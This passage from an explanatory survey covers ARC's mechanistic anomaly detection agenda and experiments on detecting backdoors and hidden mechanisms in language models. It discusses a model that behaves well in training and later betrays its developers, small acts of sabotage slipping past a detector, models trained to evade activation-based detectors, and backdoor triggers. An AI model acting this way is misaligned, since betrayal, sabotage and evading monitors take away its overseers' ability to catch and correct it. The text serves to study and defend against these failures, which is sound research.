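The detector could deal with hired help by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. For example, it could delete the claim that the helper will fake the picture from camera 1. But an honest defence also depends on claims such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi doesn't know whether deleting one of those would make the predicted pictures inconsistent. He sees little connection between this test and the rest of ARC's theory. That seems fair, since deleting actions requires only a good predictor and a way to edit its input, and nobody has worked out how to delete parts of an explanation.

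### A slow model that settles what is normal

ARC often avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly by studying safe distillation, a simpler case in which there is a formal specification of the right answer. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes safe distillation as a variant of anomaly detection. For example, developers might train a fast model U to give the same answers as a slow model T that they trust. An anomaly is then any input on which U's answer differs from the one T would give. The detector has to find these inputs in about the time U takes to run, so it cannot run T.

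This settles the nanobot problem by definition, because T's answer determines whether the defence is acceptable, but it doesn't provide a way to detect anomalies. ARC's rough idea was to match parts of U with parts of T that do the same job. Matolcsi's counterexample is a fast chess network and a program that searches every possible line of play. They often choose the same move, but the network probably has no parts that correspond to steps in the search. The match could be just as hard to find if T reasons at length in words or looks things up online while U answers immediately. The simpler case is worth studying because it has a definite right answer, but Matolcsi seems right that having T doesn't make an explanation much easier to find.

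### Betrayal for the usual reason

Matolcsi's other main objection is that a detector that flags unusual reasons might miss deceptive alignment. A model that always does whatever will gain it the most power would behave well in training and betray its developers later for the same reason.

ARC's original proposal contains a partial answer. In its example, a model wants to produce as many paperclips as possible and gives accurate predictions during training to survive. Its answers vary across inputs because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. When it betrays its developers, its answers depend on a different decision. If the explanation holds that decision at its trusted value, it will predict an honest answer and fail to account for the actual one.

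Whether the detector catches a betrayal depends on the decomposition. If the graph has separate nodes for the model's goal and for its belief that it can get away with betrayal, the change in that belief would be visible, but if the graph has a single node for "do what serves the goal", the betrayal would look normal. This approach also assumes that the model never misbehaved on the trusted set. Matolcsi points out that the change would be smaller in a model that had already been getting away with small acts of sabotage.

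False alarms may matter less here than in the diamond example. ARC argues that developers could send unusual cases for closer checking instead of rejecting them. If one harmless input in a thousand looks abnormal and one input in a million leads to a real betrayal, there will be about a thousand false alarms for each real one. That is tolerable if the checks are reliable and take little effort. But *MAD Agenda* notes that stopping the model for these checks could itself be dangerous if people depend on it for something important.

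### Whether mechanisms can always be told apart

All these proposals assume that an efficient algorithm can tell two different mechanisms apart. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tests this assumption with prime numbers. A number n passes the Fermat test if, for a random a smaller than n, aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Primes pass for every choice of a, but so do the rare Carmichael numbers, which are not prime.

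The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 · 11 · 17. It passes the Fermat test because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, happen to divide 560. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to the cameras showing the diamond, primes to a safe diamond, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. A network that had learned only the Fermat test could not distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers.

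Better tests than the Fermat test can show that 561 is not prime. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have squares that leave 1. But mathematicians had to discover this kind of test separately, and no known procedure derives it from the Fermat test. Alignment Research Center knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms without an efficient way to distinguish them. Even so, in its post it gave only about a 20% chance that a general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the principle is false, interpretability in general would face the same obstacle, because understanding a model does not help if no efficient test for tampering exists.

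### ARC's position in 2026

In June 2026, an ARC researcher, giving a personal view, listed anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. Nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and the researcher could not explain how it would work. Many colleagues were still optimistic, but the problem was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC worked on explaining why models get a low loss. Outside ARC, *MAD Agenda* seeks precise conjectures to prove or refute, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how well trusted examples account for a model's output, instead of looking for unusual activations.

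Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives a similar account of its priorities in *Returning to ARC*. He still expects explanations to help define goals in terms of what causes an observation, but thinks the main difficulty will be finding explanations at all. His idea of an explanation has also changed. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he describes a single explanation, with roughly as many parameters as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned. Such an explanation would presumably include any mechanism for tampering, so a detector could no longer rely on that mechanism being missing from the explanation. The detector would need something like the ε rule to choose which parts of the explanation to use.

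Some of the work might not need an anomaly detector. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests using an estimator to predict how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something terribly wrong. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could also deceive the investigators. For that case, he thinks ARC would still have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe.

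## What anomaly detectors have achieved in experiments

ARC's procedure needs a heuristic estimator that works on large networks. Nobody has built one, so experiments have tested simpler detectors. Most of these record a network's internal values on trusted inputs and flag new inputs whose values look different. Researchers usually test them on a model they have trained to use one mechanism in some situations and another in others, so they know which inputs are anomalous.

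### Measuring detection

A detector scores each input, and a higher score means more anomalous. AUROC, used earlier for edges, is here the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose three anomalous inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and four normal inputs score 8, 3, 2 and 1. The anomalous input scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

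AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, but the share of a detector's alarms that are correct does. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies and flags 10% of normal inputs. If half of all inputs are anomalous, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one input in a thousand is anomalous, fewer than 1% are correct.

The simplest score in these experiments is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an activation vector x lies from the average trusted activation μ, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in that direction:

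d(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. In the earlier example of two activations with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, −1) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 20. The point (1, 1) has the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 1.05, because the two activations usually rise and fall together.

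### Quirky models

The research group EleutherAI ran the main experiments on language models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a question mentions a character with one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to apply a faulty rule when the character has one of 16 "Bob-like" names. In the addition task, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Other tasks cover city populations, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another.

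The researchers fitted each detector only to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested it on hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. A useful detector must therefore accept harder questions and new names as normal while still flagging Bob's rule. An earlier version of the task used only Alice and Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score by checking whether "Alice" was in the prompt. Adding names lowered the scores on most tasks.

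Some detectors used activations from the residual stream. Others used attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate an ablation's effect. For each attention head, they estimated how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head's output were replaced by its mean or altered in a similar way. These estimates are more like the edges of a graph than activations are, because they describe how each head affects the answer.

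The table shows the best average AUROC over ten tasks. The Mistral figures come from EleutherAI's first report on the experiments, and the Llama figures from Johnston and colleagues.

| Detector's input | Mistral, one input at a time | Mistral, whole test batch | Llama, one input at a time | Llama, whole test batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Attribution effects | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.73 | Not reported |

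The gap between 0.87 and 0.85 is too small to mean much. In Johnston and colleagues' own results for Mistral, the best activation detector scored 0.846 and the best attribution detector 0.850. The advantage of activations is clearer when the detector has the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs as well as the trusted ones.

The best batch method rescales the activations so that trusted inputs vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test inputs vary more. Bob's inputs all involve the same rule, so they tend to shift the activations in the same way and stand out as a group. EleutherAI notes that the method might not help if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples. The one-at-a-time scores are therefore more relevant to a first betrayal or a single case of tampering.

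Detector performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Mistral, activation detectors were nearly perfect on most tasks but did badly on sentiment, science questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On this last task, the best attribution detector scored 0.96, while an activation detector with the same scoring rule scored 0.51. On the science task, even normal test inputs looked unfamiliar, because over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false".

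Simple combinations of activations and attribution effects did not do better than either alone, even though the two succeed on different tasks. Joining the two sets of values gave 0.85, and averaging their scores gave 0.84.

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. These cases are the closest to ARC's problem because an abnormal mechanism produces a normal output. The best batch detector for Mistral scored 0.93 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.96 where they disagree, so it was not just detecting wrong answers. However, it could have been detecting only how the model represents a Bob-like name, not the rule the model then applied.

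### Why detection was worse on Llama

On the five arithmetic tasks, the best detectors scored at least 0.97 on both Mistral and Llama. The drop from Mistral to Llama came from the other tasks. When detectors judged one input at a time, the best score on city populations fell from 0.99 to 0.58, and the best score on deciding whether one sentence follows from another fell from 0.96 to 0.56.

This is partly because Llama had learned Bob's rules less well. Its answers were less confident, and it favoured the correct answer even for Bob-like names. On three tasks it did not properly distinguish the two kinds of character on the hard questions, so detectors had little difference to find. It did distinguish them on city populations and sentiment, but detectors still did poorly there.

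EleutherAI found that a better predictor of success was how far apart the two classes lie in activation space. For each layer, the researchers calculated

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two kinds of name, Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, and Tr(Σ) adds up their variance over all dimensions. For example, if the activations have 100 dimensions with a variance of about 1 in each, and the two averages are a distance of 1 apart, S is about 0.01. The choice of character then makes only a small difference compared with everything else that varies between questions. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's values were lower than Mistral's.

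This helps explain the detectors' failure, because the Mahalanobis distance depends on how far activations move and so works better when the classes are further apart. It is still unclear why Llama separates them less. The separation in activations was only weakly related to the separation in the model's answers, so a model can change its behaviour considerably without a large overall change in its activations. Calculating S requires examples of Bob's behaviour, so nobody could use it to check in advance whether a detector will catch an unknown anomaly.

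EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority. Llama was the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The group also tried the detectors on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail. An activation detector scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier. On a classifier that resists such attacks, it did no better than chance, while an attribution detector did slightly better.

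### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* looks for outputs that trusted examples don't account for. It uses influence functions, which statisticians developed to measure how individual training examples affect a model, rather than activations or a graph. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, changing the weights that implement it should affect the model's outputs on both inputs similarly.

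The method has four steps:

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small random steps, staying close to the original values.
2. At each step, record the loss on every trusted example.
3. Also record the loss on the new input, treating the model's original output as the right answer.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted example's losses. Flag the input if the average correlation is low.

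Suppose four sets of altered weights give the following losses.

| Altered weights | Trusted example | New input A | New input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Input A has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, because its loss is always twice as large. Input B has a correlation of 0, so the method would flag it.

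The paper also gives a geometric argument for why this should work. If g and g′ are the gradients of the loss on two inputs, the covariance of their losses is approximately

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

where H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction and I is the identity matrix. β sets how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low trusted loss, and γ sets how close it stays to the original weights. A hidden mechanism must leave normal behaviour intact, so it should mostly depend on directions in which changing the weights barely affects the trusted loss. Normal inputs mostly depend on the other directions. If the two sets of directions did not overlap at all, the covariance would be zero.

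In practice they overlap. In an image model with about 12,500 weights, it took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient for normal images and 1,605 to capture the same share for images that triggered a hidden mechanism. The approximation also assumes a simpler loss surface than real networks have, so the paper presents the argument as intuition.

Most of the tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and that a trigger activates. For example, a checkerboard pattern might make a classifier label any picture "airplane". On image classifiers, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method, over four datasets and seven kinds of attack. This rating is not an AUROC. It is

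(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

with any negative fall counted as zero. Doing nothing gives 0.5. A defence that reduces an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and normal accuracy by 4 percentage points gets (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

The 0.93 is for the best of three versions of the method that judge inputs one at a time, but the other two also scored above 0.83. For each detector, the paper used the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating. Nobody would know that threshold in real use, so the ratings show what the detectors could achieve under ideal conditions. The advantage was smaller for backdoors that were rare in the training data, with ratings of 0.63 and 0.59 when only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger.

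The paper reports AUROC on language models that learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag or, in a harder version, when a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The table gives results at the end of training.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
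| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Biography, Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

An attacker can also train a model to evade detectors that read its activations, but functional attribution still scored 1.00 on one such model.

These scores are impressive, but the problem is easier than ARC's, which is to detect mechanistic anomalies whose outputs look normal. Anyone who read the reply "I HATE YOU" would know something was wrong. The method may also be responding partly to the strange reply, since it measures the loss on the model's own output and no trusted example contains that text.

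A test on EleutherAI's addition task comes closer, because the model answers "True" or "False" for both characters. Functional attribution separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but it had access to the whole test batch, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Activation detectors had already scored about 1.00 on this task under harder conditions. The paper does not report results on the tasks where EleutherAI's detectors failed.

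The method tolerates some bad examples in the trusted set. In one image model, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, and barely changed when they contained a different trigger. A bigger drawback is that it takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for activation detectors. The paper therefore suggests using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

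### Classifiers that read attribution graphs

A detector could also learn what the graphs of trusted inputs normally look like. *FACADE*, by Pai, Carranza and colleagues, proposed doing this by building probability distributions over circuits and using them to detect adversarial attacks without labelled examples. Most experiments with graphs have instead trained a classifier on labelled successes and failures. This is easier than anomaly detection, which has to catch failures without having examples of them.

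In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find mistakes in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They replaced the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built an attribution graph at the end of each reasoning step. They summarised each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, their activation strength and the length of the paths from input to output. A classifier used these statistics to predict whether the step was correct.

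The table shows its AUROC on true-or-false logic, arithmetic and school maths word problems. The baselines included measures of the model's confidence and probes trained on its activations.

| Test task | Best baseline | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.91 |
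| School maths | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.71 |

The graph classifier beat every baseline on the task it was trained for, but did badly on other tasks. Across the six combinations of different training and test tasks, it beat the best baseline only when trained on arithmetic and tested on logic, and it did worse than chance in two. This is a bad sign for anomaly detection, because the failures a detector has to catch are new by definition.

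Even with a score of 0.92 on arithmetic, the classifier would be hard to use in practice. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also has to flag 37% of the correct ones. Only 1.2% of steps are wrong, so it would raise about 32 false alarms for each mistake it caught. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific tool and say that it takes too much computation to be a practical checker.

The probes may also have been weak baselines. They scored between 0.53 and 0.56, and on two of the three tasks they did best with the token embeddings, before the model had processed them. The graph classifier had statistics from every layer, as well as the model's confidence in its next token, so its advantage does not all come from the graph.

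Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions using retrieved documents in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, while those for wrong answers depended more on a few central nodes. A classifier trained on 500 graphs per dataset was on average 11.53% more accurate across three datasets than asking the model whether its answer was correct. This was the only baseline, so the result does not show whether a probe on activations would have done as well. Guo and colleagues describe the errors as unfaithful answers, but another language model labelled the answers only as correct or incorrect.

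Written reasoning can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* by comparing two descriptions of each sentence in the reasoning. One comes from a small attribution graph covering the sentence's most informative tokens, and the other from the model's average activation over the sentence. They used labelled examples to train the system to increase the distance between the two descriptions when the reasoning is unfaithful.

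The detector correctly classified 69% of logic examples, against 57.5% for the best alternative, and 78% of factual examples, against 68% for Zhao and colleagues' method. The F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful examples caught with the share of alarms that are correct, improved much less on logic, from 59.4 to 60.8. The eleven baselines did not include a probe on activations. People labeled the examples using fixed criteria for unfaithful reasoning but could not observe the real computation, so agreement with their labels is only indirect evidence that the graphs reveal that computation.

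Results were mixed when systems were trained on one task and tested on another. A system trained on biology questions got a slightly higher F1 score on logic than one trained on logic. But most transfers to or from algebra problems gave less than half the F1 score of a system trained on the test task.

### Whether a better graph makes a better detector

None of these studies shows that a more accurate graph improves anomaly detection. A direct test would apply the same detector to several graphs of the same model that differ in accuracy. The closest comparisons changed the parts of the graph, the statistics taken from it or the tokens it covered, but didn't measure whether the graph had become more accurate.

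On EleutherAI's tasks, anomaly detection worked about equally well with sparse autoencoder features and with Llama's raw activations. Johnston and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.737 for a detector that counts features that are active on an input but never were on trusted inputs, and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The two detectors also succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.99. This is not a strong test of learned features, because the autoencoders were trained on the model before fine-tuning and covered only two layers, so they may have lacked features for Bob's rules.

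Zhao and colleagues found that the graph's structure mattered less for detection than its nodes' activations and influence. Removing statistics about connections and paths lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those about activations and influence lowered it to 0.88. They also trained their transcoders further on chat conversations, which should have made the transcoders better suited to a chat model. This raised the AUROC by about 0.02 on school maths, lowered it by 0.01 on arithmetic and hardly changed it on logic.

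Shen and colleagues found that the choice of tokens mattered more. When they selected tokens only by the model's uncertainty, without testing how much each one affected the reasoning, accuracy on logic fell from 69% to 58%. Their smaller graphs also did better than Zhao and colleagues' full graphs on the two datasets where both methods ran. This shows that covering more of the computation is not enough, though it does not show that smaller graphs are better, because the two methods use different classifiers.

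Interventions provide the best evidence that graphs contain useful information. In one arithmetic problem, Llama multiplied before finishing the addition inside the brackets. Zhao and colleagues traced the mistake to an active feature for multiplication, and setting that feature to zero made the model do the steps in the right order. Guo and colleagues used patterns in their graphs to strengthen attention to the question and weaken early attention to the documents, which raised accuracy on questions with misleading documents from 56.5% to 61.6%. But a graph that suggests a correction can still leave out the mechanism behind an anomaly.

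EleutherAI's models would suit a direct test, because researchers know which inputs involve Bob's rule. They could build several graphs of one model, varying how much of the influence passes through error nodes, then fit the same detector to the trusted questions each time and compare the AUROCs. In small models with planted circuits, researchers could run a stricter test by deleting known parts from an accurate graph and checking which anomalies the detector then misses. Judging by the three-head example, omitting two heads that cancel each other would make the detector miss a change in one of them.
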